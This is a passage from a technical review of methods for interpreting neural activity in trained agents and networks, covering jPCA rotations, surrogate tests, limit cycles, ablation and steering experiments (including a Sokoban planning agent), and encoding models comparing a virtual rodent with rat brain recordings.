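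Lebedev and colleagues also used ordinary regression to turn the monkey data into a figure of eight, and the fit carried over to held-out reaches. They conclude that the shape comes from the method, which goes a little too far. Their regression specified the curve's position at every moment, whereas jPCA has to predict the velocity from the state alone, with one matrix for all moments and conditions. jPCA can fail, and usually does when researchers apply it to muscle activity.

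The argument about sequences still holds. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) makes a related argument about activity that spreads across a population as a wave. It also notes that researchers have applied jPCA to visual, prefrontal and parietal areas as well as motor ones, and to tasks such as estimating an interval or judging a stimulus. Many kinds of processing activate cells in a consistent order, so finding a rotation does little to identify which kind is occurring.

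### Smooth activity and surrogate data

PCA can also make ordinary data look rhythmic. If activity changes smoothly, its leading principal components tend to look like slow waves even when the activity is random, and plotting one wave against another gives a curved path. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Shinn from the same year on how such patterns mislead. The directions of highest variance may not correspond to the process that produced the data.

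Researchers can test for this with surrogate data. Tensor maximum entropy, a method Elsayed and Cunningham published in 2017, generates random datasets with the same covariances as the real one across units, across time and across conditions. These surrogates are as smooth as the real data and their units are as strongly correlated, but they lack any more specific coordination between which units are active and when. If the real data have a much higher $R^2$ than the surrogates, smoothness and correlations between units can't fully explain the fit.

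This test does not answer the objection about sequences, because the surrogates do not preserve the order in which units peak. The unconnected sensor-copying units in the example above could easily pass it, as long as the size of their waves varied between conditions. Merel and colleagues report no comparison with surrogates for the rodent, but its policy units would probably pass too, because they peak in the same order in all four tasks.

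### Rotations from the body

If units can rotate by copying sensors, the next question is whether that happens in practice. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network received joint angles, joint speeds and muscle activity with a delay of 50 milliseconds. In a posture task it had to return the arm to its place after a push, and in a reaching task it had to move to a target. The team also trained versions with no recurrent connections, which can only react to their current input. They then calculated how well pure rotation described the activity:

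| $R^2$ of the rotation fit | Posture | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, with recurrent connections | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Output layer, without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Joint angles and speeds | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Muscle activity | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Rotations were weaker without recurrent connections but still significantly stronger than in surrogate data. They persisted because the angle and speed of a swinging joint already trace a loop when plotted against each other. If the angle follows $\cos\omega t$, the speed follows $-\sin\omega t$, a quarter of a cycle apart. Even in the recurrent network, a linear model could predict the rotating activity almost perfectly from the sensory signals ($R^2 = 0.99$).

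In monkeys, too, rotation described activity in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, about as well as activity in motor cortex (0.49 and 0.41, respectively, in the posture task). In *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, Sani and Shanechi (2021) take the results to mean that rotations in motor cortex may rely on feedback from the moving limb.

Kalidindi and colleagues don't claim that feedback is the only source of rotations. Earlier networks had produced them with no feedback about the movement, so recurrent connections can be enough. Networks trained with no delay also produced rotations, so delay isn't necessary either. The task matters more. When the network had to follow a target moving at constant speed, the rotational fit dropped to 0.13. That was still significantly better than the fit for the surrogates, so a significant result doesn't mean that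 rotation describes most of the activity.

*Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (2019) gives a partial answer from monkeys that tracked a target by applying force. Changing the delay of the visual feedback altered the timing of the monkeys' small corrections, but not the rotations in motor cortex activity. The researchers interpret the rotations as an internal process that estimates the current situation from noisy signals. On this view, the brain generates the rhythm and uses it for feedback control.

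The feedback objection applies strongly to the virtual rodent. Its policy layers receive joint angles and joint speeds at every step, and during a gallop these repeat with every stride. Activity that rotates in a plane in time with the stride could therefore get its rhythm from the policy, from the legs, or from a loop through both. One test would be to hold the policy's body signal constant from the middle of a stride. If the rotation continued for several cycles, that would show that the policy can produce the rhythm by itself.

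### A robot arm with 512 recurrent units

*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied how rotations in population activity affect movement, using a flexible robot arm at Peking University. Twelve artificial muscles move the arm by contracting when an electric current heats them. The team trained the controller in simulation with soft actor-critic. The reward penalised distance from the target and the use of current, and added 100 whenever the tip came within 2 millimetres of the target. The trained network then controlled the physical arm with an average error below 5 millimetres.

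The policy network has a layer of 512 LSTM units between a linear input layer and a linear output layer. Chen and colleagues reduced the recurrent activity to 30 principal components and applied jPCA. The angle between the state and its velocity was close to 90 degrees, and the $R^2$ of the jPCA fit was significantly higher than in surrogate data. The rotations appeared in the recurrent layer but not in the input layer or the muscle signals. Feedforward controllers, which have no recurrent layer, showed much weaker and less coherent rotations.

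This seems to conflict with Kalidindi and colleagues, whose networks rotated without recurrent connections. One likely reason is that their networks received joint speeds as well as angles from the simulated arm, while the robot's controllers receive no speeds, only the position of the tip, the joint angles, the muscle lengths and the target. Speed is a quarter of a cycle out of phase with position, which makes a loop easy to produce, and a feedforward network that receives only positions lacks that signal. The feedforward controllers also moved the arm less accurately, so their sensory input differed from that of the recurrent controllers. The comparison shows that recurrence strengthens rotations in this robot, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the body.

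To see what movement a rotation produces, Chen and colleagues converted the first axis of the fastest jPCA plane into a pattern of activity across the 512 units. They held this pattern in the recurrent layer for 60 time steps and let the output layer turn it into muscle currents. With every combination of sensors, the arm moved at close to 90 degrees to the direction of the reach. The angle was well off 90 degrees, however, when the arm had only three independent controls instead of twelve. The team concludes that rotations drive sideways movements that correct the arm's course.

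This conclusion has two problems. A pattern held constant for 60 steps doesn't rotate, so the experiment measures the effect of pushing the activity in one direction, not of rotation. The choice of direction is also partly arbitrary, because a rotation passes through every direction in its plane and the second axis would represent it just as well as the first.

An angle near 90 degrees could also easily arise by chance, because in three dimensions half of all random directions lie within 30 degrees of a right angle to the reach. The angles would need to be compared with those from other axes of the same activity. However, the deviation with three controls suggests that the result isn't automatic.

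The team's other analyses make a right angle even more likely. A separate set of directions in the activity accounted for most of the signal about the target ($R^2$ of 0.8 to 0.9), while the jPCA directions accounted for little of it ($R^2$ below 0.15). An axis that carries little information about the target is unlikely to push the arm towards it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings of 141 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, taken from the study by Kalidindi and colleagues. They mapped neural activity onto the hand's path using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. When they passed the first jPCA signal through the same map, it swung from side to side across the path. This is only a correlation, since nobody manipulated the neurons to test whether the arm would move.

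The team's pruning test is better evidence that the rotating units matter. They scored each unit by its weight in the rotation plane and by how closely it followed the phase of the rotation. Cutting the connections of the highest-scoring units increased the reaching error more than cutting those of random units. But units with large weights in a jPCA plane also tend to have the most variable activity, and removing very active units might do more damage whether or not they rotate. A fairer control would remove equally active units that contribute little to the rotation.

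The robot also showed separate patterns for preparing and carrying out a reach, as monkeys do. The main direction of variation in the first 1.2 seconds was nearly at right angles to the main direction afterwards. Chance again explains part of this, because two random directions in 30 dimensions are about 82 degrees apart on average. It explains the change over training less easily. Around episode 2,000, the angle shifted suddenly towards 90 degrees, stable rotations appeared and the arm began to reach accurately. All three changes may result from learning to control the arm, so their timing doesn't show that the rotations made the reaches accurate.

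The robot arm case answers the objection about smoothness but only partly answers the one about feedback. It doesn't answer the objection about sequences, because the surrogates remove sequences along with rotations.

### Loops that recover from a push

jPCA also leaves out what happens after a disturbance. In the equation $\dot x = xM$, there is a circle through every point. If something pushes the state outwards, it carries on round a larger circle and never comes back. An agent whose activity behaved this way would accumulate errors. A limit cycle is different, because the state returns to the same loop after a small push.

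*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for limit cycles in agents that navigate mazes or play Procgen games. Some agents were trained with PPO and others with evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a network and shift the weights towards the more successful ones. For memory, the agents used a simple recurrent network, gated recurrent units or Mamba, a recent state space model.

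In the maze task, agents see only the 3 by 3 block of squares around them on a 10 by 10 grid, and they attempt the same maze repeatedly. Each time they reach the goal, the environment moves them back to the start, but their hidden state carries over, so they can use what they have learned about the maze. After a few attempts, the agents settled on a route. Their hidden states then traced a closed loop, once per attempt, and returned to the loop after a disturbance. The same happened in most of the games.

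To measure the recovery, Li and colleagues used a finite-time Lyapunov indicator. They ran the agent twice, the second time with a tiny change to its state, and measured the gap $\delta$ between the two runs at each step. The indicator is the average change in the logarithm of the gap over $K$ steps. The intermediate terms cancel, so only the first and last gaps matter:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k} = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

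(The paper divides by $K-1$, which makes almost no difference over the 1,000 steps it uses.) If the gap shrinks from 0.010 to 0.001 in 100 steps, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 0.1}{100} \approx -0.023$$

per step. A negative value means that the runs converge, and a positive value means that they separate. The values for trained networks were concentrated below zero, and those for networks with random weights were above it.

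The baseline of random networks is hard to interpret. Random weights don't always make activity diverge, since the untrained LSTMs discussed earlier lose about half of their cell state at each step. But an untrained agent has no settled route, so a small change in its hidden state may change its actions and then its observations, which would make the two runs diverge. Feeding both runs the same recorded observations would separate this effect from the network's own dynamics.

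A state that settles to a fixed point also has a negative indicator, so a negative indicator alone doesn't establish a limit cycle either. The evidence for a cycle is the negative indicator together with the closed loops, which returned to within about 0.00001 of their starting point in the full hidden-state space.

### How much of the cycle comes from repetition

An agent that repeats the same route sees the same things in the same order. Li and colleagues use this to explain why cycles form. Suppose that, for any given observation, one update of the network multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $c$, where $c < 1$. If the observations repeat every $T$ steps, one full repetition multiplies the distance by at most $c^T$. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one state returns to itself after each repetition, and that all other states converge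 to it over many repetitions.

With an indicator of −0.023, the gap shrinks to about 0.977 of its previous size at each step. After an attempt of 50 steps, $0.977^{50} \approx 0.31$ of the original gap remains. After five attempts, less than 1% remains.

The theorem assumes only that the effect of the network's starting state gradually fades. The same network would settle into a cycle if its input were any short film on repeat. So the periodicity can come entirely from the input, even though the environment never resets the hidden state.

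Li and colleagues accept that repetition makes a cycle possible, but argue that it isn't sufficient. They started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it one recorded series of observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps. Many runs settled into stable loops, but most of these were "ghost orbits", in which the network's actions would not have produced the observations it was receiving. In a real maze, the agent would have left the route, breaking the loop. Only a few tight clusters of loops gave the right actions, and the team found no such loops in random networks.

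This shows that training matters, because the agent has to choose the actions that make its observations repeat, but it doesn't show that the network generates the rhythm. The ghost orbits are evidence that repeated input can produce stable loops without useful behaviour. A more direct test would be to hold the input constant once the cycle has formed. If the hidden state kept circling, the network could sustain the rhythm itself, and if it settled to a point, the rhythm depended on the observations.

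Other evidence suggests that repetition plays a role. The hidden state took much longer to recover from a push in Bossfight and Bigfish, games where enemies or other fish move independently of the agent and observations don't repeat as neatly. All the experiments used tasks that restart, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents in continuous tasks may behave differently.

Even if repetition causes the loop, the loop can contain useful information. Similar routes had loops in similar places. The correlation between distances among routes and distances among loops was 0.95 for a Mamba agent in the mazes, and 0.75 to 0.85 in the game Jumper. When the team gave a maze agent a hidden state from a loop it had formed earlier, the agent could take the best route almost at once, settling after about 50 steps instead of 250. The hidden state therefore contains information about the route before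 the agent starts repeating it.

The rodent's strides also provide a repeating input without the task restarting. Its gallop may well be a limit cycle of the network and body together. Disturbing the hidden state mid-stride would help test this.

### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

Researchers may also want to know whether the activity of two agents, such as simulated rodents trained from different random seeds, changes over time by the same rule. Similarity scores that compare geometry can miss a difference in this rule. If one network's activity goes round a circle once a second and another's goes round the same circle 4.5 times a second, the two networks visit the same states but move between them at different speeds.

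Dynamical similarity analysis compares the movement. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe it in three steps:

1. Combine the activity at each moment with the activity at several earlier moments. In this longer description, even a complicated rule can become nearly linear.
2. Fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next state from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's axes to bring the two matrices as close together as possible, and measure the difference that remains:

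$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert_F$$

where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. With 50 measurements a second, the slow circle turns by 7.2 degrees per step and the fast one by 32.4. No choice of axes can make these equal, and the distance is about 0.62. Two networks with the same speed would have a distance of zero even if their circles lay in different planes.

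The original procedure is slow, so Behrad and colleagues developed faster ways to align the matrices and an automatic way to choose how many dimensions to keep. In simulated networks, their version was unaffected by changes that only distorted a ring of states, but it detected when the ring became a line.

The method has the same limitation as jPCA for agents with bodies. The matrix $A$ describes how activity changed while the agent was moving, so it includes the effects of the body and surroundings. Two rodents that gallop at the same speed could have similar matrices because their legs move alike, even if one rodent's network generates the rhythm and the other's follows it.

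## Silencing and stimulating units to test what they do

Decoders, similarity scores, sorted heatmaps and rotation planes describe an agent's activity without interfering with it, so they do not show whether its behaviour depends on that activity. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a small recurrent network trained to continue a chaotic time series. One unit fluctuated so faintly that ranking units by activity would have missed it. When the researchers removed units in many combinations and measured how the output changed, they found that this unit contributed a great deal, because later operations transformed its faint signal into a large one. They also cite an example of the opposite, a macaque study that decoded information about a task from brain regions with no causal role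 in it.

The remedy is to change the activity and see what the agent does. With $a(t)$ for the activity of a unit or a group of units at time $t$, the main interventions are:

- **Clamping** holds the activity at a constant, $a(t) := c$, usually zero or the unit's own mean. This is the usual way to silence a unit.
- **Removing** a unit, or lesioning it, holds everything it sends or stores at zero for the whole run. In a recurrent network the other units then drift from their normal course as well.
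- **Overwriting** replaces the activity with a pattern recorded at another time, such as the average activity during a spin.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a decoder's weights, $a(t) := a(t) + \alpha w$. This pushes the activity towards one reading of the decoder, such as "left".

Clamping and removing test whether a behaviour needs the units. Overwriting and steering test whether a pattern of activity can bring the behaviour about.

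### The rodent between its taps

Merel and colleagues used clamping and overwriting in the two-tap task. They analysed two seeds that relied on rears or spinning jumps. Between the first and second taps, they clamped the units that responded most strongly to these movements to their mean values, varying how many they clamped at once.

Clamping policy units impaired the agent more than clamping core units in both seeds. The agent could no longer perform the spinning jump when 64 units of the final policy layer were clamped, but it still jumped when core units were clamped, though it sometimes missed the orb.

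The policy result is less informative than it looks, because every command to the body passes through the final policy layer and the 64 clamped units are half of that layer. Clamping any half might ruin a spinning jump. Clamping 64 randomly chosen units would test this, but Merel and colleagues describe no such control. Another useful control would be to check whether the agent can still run while the jump units are clamped.

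The policy reads the core at every step, yet it still produced the jump when those core units were clamped. This fits the proposal that the core supplies context and the policy supplies movement. But some of the difference between the layers could come from the clamp disturbing core units less than policy units. Core activity changes slowly, and a unit with a ten-second cycle gets through only 8% of it in the 0.8 seconds between taps, so holding it at its mean for that interval would hardly change it. A policy unit that follows the stride would go through three or four cycles in the same time.

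To stimulate a layer, the team averaged its activity over natural performances of a behaviour and wrote this changing pattern into the layer's cell state. During the two-tap task, this sometimes made the agent spin as it does when searching the maze. Stimulation worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. In the core, it rarely produced spins but occasionally produced dashes, similar to how many of the agents search for orbs.

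Success also depended on the agent's posture and on what it was already doing. Both this and the last layer's advantage are to be expected, since the policy layers keep receiving signals from the body, and later layers can counteract a pattern imposed on earlier ones. The dashes are better evidence for a division of labour, because stimulating the core produced a different kind of behaviour rather than just a weaker spin. But the dashes were sporadic, and the comparison still needs a control in which the researchers replay an equally strong pattern from another behaviour.

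### States the network never visits

A clamp can also put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, and the network's response to that state may reveal little about its normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the joint activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius $r$, and the states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both occur naturally. Copying the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it lies $\sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41r$ from the centre. They prove that enough copying of this kind will produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the units' axes.

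Pushing a network's activity outside its normal range can be harmless. If $h$ is the normal part of the activity, $v$ is the unnatural part, and the next layer's weights $W$ cancel $v$, so that $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. It does harm when the unnatural activity activates a pathway that is normally dormant. The agent might then even behave as the researcher predicted, but through a pathway it never otherwise uses.

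For this reason, researchers often replace a unit's activation with its mean rather than with zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that clamping to zero was so disruptive that more of a language model had to be left intact to preserve its performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least damage, so the damage that remains is less likely to come from a badly chosen value.

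Clamping units to their means can also put the network in an unnatural state. The rodent's policy activity rotates during a gallop, so its mean is the centre of the circle, which the activity never passes through. In the idealised layer of 128 units, whose activity traces a circle of radius 8, clamping every second unit to its mean leaves the layer about 5.7 (roughly 70% of the radius) from the nearest point on the circle.

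Resampling partly solves this problem. It gives each unit in the group the value it had at another randomly chosen moment, instead of a constant. If all the values come from the same moment, the group's pattern is natural, but its combination with the activity of the rest of the layer may not be, as the circle example shows.

It also helps to vary the strength of the intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put clamping, resampling and swapping on one scale. They worked with language models that judged statements true or false, but the arithmetic carries over to an agent. Suppose a unit's activity is 4 when the agent jumps and 2 when it runs. The midpoint $m$ is 3, and the contrast $\Delta$, running minus jumping, is −2. During a jump, clamping the unit to a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

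$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged. A dose of 0, which here means clamping the unit's activation at 3, erases the difference between jumping and running, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its running value. Clamping the activation to zero gives a dose of $\lambda = 2 \times 3 / (-2) = -3$. A researcher who meant to delete the unit's signal would have pushed the unit well past its running value.

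A researcher can vary the strength of the intervention to see whether the behaviour changes steadily or fails only at extreme values. If it fails only at values the unit never normally takes, the failure is more likely due to the unnatural state than to the unit's usual role.

### Specific effects and general damage

A damaged network may also fail for reasons unrelated to the function under study. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) encountered this problem in *How Do You Act?*, an early study of lesions in deep reinforcement learning. They trained one type of agent on three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging up a pole on a cart and then balancing it. The policy network had two layers, of 400 and 300 units, and no recurrent connections. They clamped a window of neighbouring units to zero, covering between 5% and 90% of a layer, and slid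 the window along the layer.

Clamping 30% of the units in the first layer usually impaired performance in the two swing-up tasks but had no effect on balancing. Clamping 30% of the units in the second layer nearly always severely impaired performance in the two tasks with a cart, but often had little effect in the task without one. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart.

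This pattern comes from comparing separately trained networks, one for each task. Another training run on the same task might distribute the work differently, and the researchers caution that results from a single agent may not generalise. Some lesions increased the reward, so a unit in a trained network does not necessarily help.

They also mapped how the first layer's activity changed over an episode. While an intact agent balanced the pole, its activity alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. In lesioned agents that failed, the activity left its normal course and never formed the two paths. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the pattern is essential to the task. But an agent that drops the pole stops receiving the observations that go with balancing, so its activity would lose the pattern whatever caused the failure. One could test this by feeding the lesioned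 network the observations recorded from a successful episode and checking whether the paths return.

Lin and colleagues used better controls when they lesioned time cells, which are tuned to particular moments in an interval, and ramping cells, whose activity changes steadily as the interval passes. They lesioned from 5 to 125 of the 128 recurrent units in steps of five. For each of 50 agents, they repeated this with 50 random selections of time cells, 50 of ramping cells and 50 of units of any kind. In both the duration task and the memory task, accuracy fell towards chance as the lesions grew, and it fell equally for all three groups.

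The researchers then separated a unit's direct effect on the agent's actions from its effect on other units. Lesioning a unit set its hidden state and cell state to zero at every step, which also disturbed all the units connected to it. In the silencing experiment, the recurrent layer ran normally. At each step, the researchers copied its activity, set the chosen units to zero in the copy, and computed the action from the copy, so the other units behaved exactly as they would have in an intact agent.

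Many more units had to be silenced than lesioned before accuracy dropped. Lin and colleagues infer that time cells and ramping cells contribute largely by keeping the recurrent activity on its normal trajectory, and much less by sending a time signal directly to the policy.

That inference is plausible, but part of the gap follows from the design. Only a few actions in these tasks matter, mainly the final choice. Silencing can change the outcome only at those steps, whereas a lesion corrupts the memory throughout a 40-step delay.

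The equal damage also needs careful interpretation, because the random groups were drawn from the whole layer and so included time cells and ramping cells. When there weren't enough cells of one type to fill a group, the researchers added other units, and any two groups of 125 out of 128 units are almost identical. The smaller lesions are therefore more informative, and a group that excluded time cells and ramping cells would have been a better control.

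Lesions harmed performance much less in agents trained on a version of the memory task where "left" was always correct. These agents needed no memory and could do without much of their recurrent layer, so the failures in the original task probably reflect lost memory rather than a general inability to act.

### When other units cover the loss

Lesions can also miss a unit's contribution. If two units carry the same signal and the agent needs only one of them, removing either one alone won't change its behavior, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

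In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a very small network that played the video game Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play. Removing one particular neuron had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than any other single lesion. Presumably the neuron went on sending misleading signals without its self-connection, whereas removing it stopped its signals altogether.

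Their solution was to remove units in many combinations and calculate each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine restoring the units to an empty network one by one in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

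Here $S$ is the set of units restored before unit $i$, and $v$ is the network's performance. If either of two interchangeable units can raise performance from 0 to 1, the one restored first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each is restored first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of ½, whereas lesioning them one at a time would give both zero. In the Space Invaders network, the neuron that had seemed unimportant ranked first by this measure.

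A layer of 128 units has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible combinations of silenced units, so researchers can only sample them. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orderings of the units for a much smaller network. Many combinations are also severe lesions, which again raises the problem of unnatural states.

Other parts of a network may also seem to take over when one part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a language model, where knocking out one layer increased the effect of another. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They measured the contribution $E$ of downstream units to the correct answer while varying the dose $\lambda$ applied to the few units that carried most of the signal. Within the natural range, the contribution followed a straight line:

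$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 units and directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. A negative slope means that the unit opposes the main signal, and that its opposition fades when the signal weakens. One such unit counted against the correct answer by 2.1 points in the intact model and in favour of it by 3.9 under the strongest doses. A single lesion would have made this unit look like a backup switching on, but the graded doses showed that it had been opposing the main signal all along.

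### Steering an agent's plan in Sokoban

Some of the experiments that most directly connect a decoder to an agent's behaviour use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reported that an agent's activity predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and that this representation of the plan affected its behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether changing such a plan would change the whole route.

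The agent has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each action. Each layer is laid out like the 8 by 8 board, with 32 units for every square. The agent learned from reward alone and has no built-in model of how moves change the game.

The team trained linear decoders (probes) to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both predictions had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". Each probe received only the 32 units for the square in question, so it had just 160 weights. On new episodes, the probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself.

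The researchers steered the agent by adding a probe's weights for the desired answer to the cell state at chosen squares. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors scaled to the same size.

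| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Some random directions worked well and others hardly at all, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so almost any strong intervention on the short route can sometimes divert the agent. The probe directions were much more reliable. Steering failed when $\alpha$ was too small to change the plan and also when it was too large, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activity leaving its natural range.

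The diversions have another possible explanation. Because an agent never steps onto a wall, the probes' "never" direction may partly mean "wall". Adding it to the short route could make that route look blocked, so the agent would go round even if the intervention hadn't directly edited its plan.

A further experiment largely avoids this difficulty because it improved the agent's performance, which general damage is unlikely to do. In 200 other levels, the agent's habitual first push blocked a corridor that it needed later, and it solved none of them. It could solve most of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving, giving the network more time to compute. Adding only directions, and no "never", also let it solve levels it otherwise failed. The effect depended on the layer, though. In the second layer, changing the plan for the box alone worked no better than a random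 push.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent with 96 channels, each a map of the board with one unit per square. They inspected every channel, without using probes, and found 59 that marked future paths, for example by being active wherever a box would later move right. They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation and the other channels. This removes stored plans while keeping activity fairly close to normal.

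Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because erasing more channels should do more damage, the team also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. The rodent's silencing experiment needed a size-matched comparison like this one. The researchers found the same kinds of channels in four more training runs.

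They also compared how well channels and probes could be used to control behaviour, by trying to make the agent take a different next action at 10,000 moments of play. Using channels that encode only the next action worked about 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because these channels are so close to the output. Using channels for the movement of boxes worked 86.3% of the time, and using the corresponding probe worked 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the success rates were 53.2% with channels and 20.7% with the probe. These are much lower than the success rates of Bush and colleagues, but the tests differ. The agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and it was pushing one in many of the 10,000 moments.

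Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker results to channels that correlate with the plan but do not drive it. A probe trained on recordings gives weight to any channel that improves its predictions, whether or not the rest of the network uses it to choose an action. Steering with the probe therefore applies part of the intervention to channels that do not affect the move.

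## Comparing the agent's layers with recordings from brains

Researchers can also interpret a layer by comparing it with part of a brain. If an agent and an animal do the same task and the layer's activity is similar to the brain area's, what neuroscientists know about that area might help explain the layer. Most studies do the reverse and use the agent to try to work out what the brain area does.

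### Predicting cells from units

The usual method is an encoding model, which predicts the activity of one brain cell from a layer:

$$\hat y_c(t) = \sum_i w_{ci}\,x_i(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$, $\hat y_c(t)$ is the predicted activity of cell $c$, and the researchers fit separate weights $w_{ci}$ for each cell. They test the prediction on held-out data.

Even if a layer predicts activity in motor cortex well, that is weak evidence that the two are alike, because the activity of motor cortex cells varies with movement, and so does that of the units in any network that moves a similar body in the same way. Researchers therefore fit a second model that predicts each cell's activity from measured movement, such as joint angles and speeds, and check whether the layer predicts it more accurately.

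Even this comparison can favour the layer unfairly. Suppose a cell's activity follows the product of a joint's angle and its speed, and the two vary independently around zero. No weighted sum of angle and speed can predict the cell, but a layer could predict it perfectly if one of its units responded to the product. A large layer contains many such non-linear combinations even before training, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful extra baseline.

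A match with brain recordings could help researchers interpret the agent in two modest ways. It could suggest what to look for in a layer. If the layer resembles a brain area involved in planning, a researcher might look for plans in it and then overwrite them to see whether the behaviour changes. A match could also be a sign that a pattern in the agent comes from the task rather than an accident of one training run.

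But an encoding model can fit well using only a few of the layer's units. If 10 of a layer's 128 units predicted every recorded cell perfectly, the fit would be perfect whether or not the other 118 resembled anything in the brain. Researchers would have to predict the units from the cells to find out how much of the agent's activity resembles the brain's.

### A virtual rat that imitates real ones

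An encoding model requires the network and the animal to be doing the same thing at the same moment. The 2019 virtual rodent generated its own movements, so its activity can't be matched to a rat's moment by moment. Aldarondo and colleagues therefore trained its successor to imitate freely moving rats. They had recordings from the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. In both areas, the network's activity predicted the neurons' firing better than any feature of the rats' movements did.

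They take this to be consistent with both areas implementing inverse dynamics, which means calculating the commands that will produce a wanted movement. The equation of motion for a jointed body shows what this involves:

$$\tau = M(q)\,\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + g(q) - J(q)^{\mathsf T} f$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, and the dots mark their speeds and accelerations. $M$ is the body's inertia, $c$ covers the forces that moving limbs exert on one another, $g$ is gravity, and the last term is the effect of contact forces $f$ from the ground. A physics simulator calculates the movement from the torques $\tau$, and inverse dynamics does the reverse.

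A foreleg held still in the same posture needs very different torques when it carries the rat's weight and when it hangs in the air. A network that imitates a rat has to work out the right torques, because it receives target postures and must produce commands. If the cells help to solve the same problem, the network should predict their activity better than joint angles do.

Other explanations predict this result too. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* compares motor cortex recordings from monkeys cycling at different speeds with recurrent networks trained to generate the monkeys' muscle activity. The networks' activity accounted for single cells better than the muscle activity did. The paper attributes this to low tangling, meaning that similar states of the network don't lead in very different directions, which keeps the movement smooth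 and robust. Cells might therefore resemble a controller's units because both need orderly internal activity, even if they calculate different things. Almani and colleagues note that the imitation network also fitted the rat recordings better than alternative representational models did, which strengthens the case for inverse dynamics but doesn't settle it.

The original paper undercounted cells. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) explain in an *Author Correction* that a bug in their processing code had deleted short stretches of spikes from some cells, which their quality filters then rejected. The corrected data contain 2,654 cells in the striatum and 1,177 in motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. The number of cells predicted rose from 732 to 1,788 in the striatum and from 769 to 1,095 in motor cortex. The conclusions did not change, and the effects were of similar size. Since the bug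 had excluded nearly half of the cells, the similar results are a reasonable check that the original sample wasn't unusually favourable.

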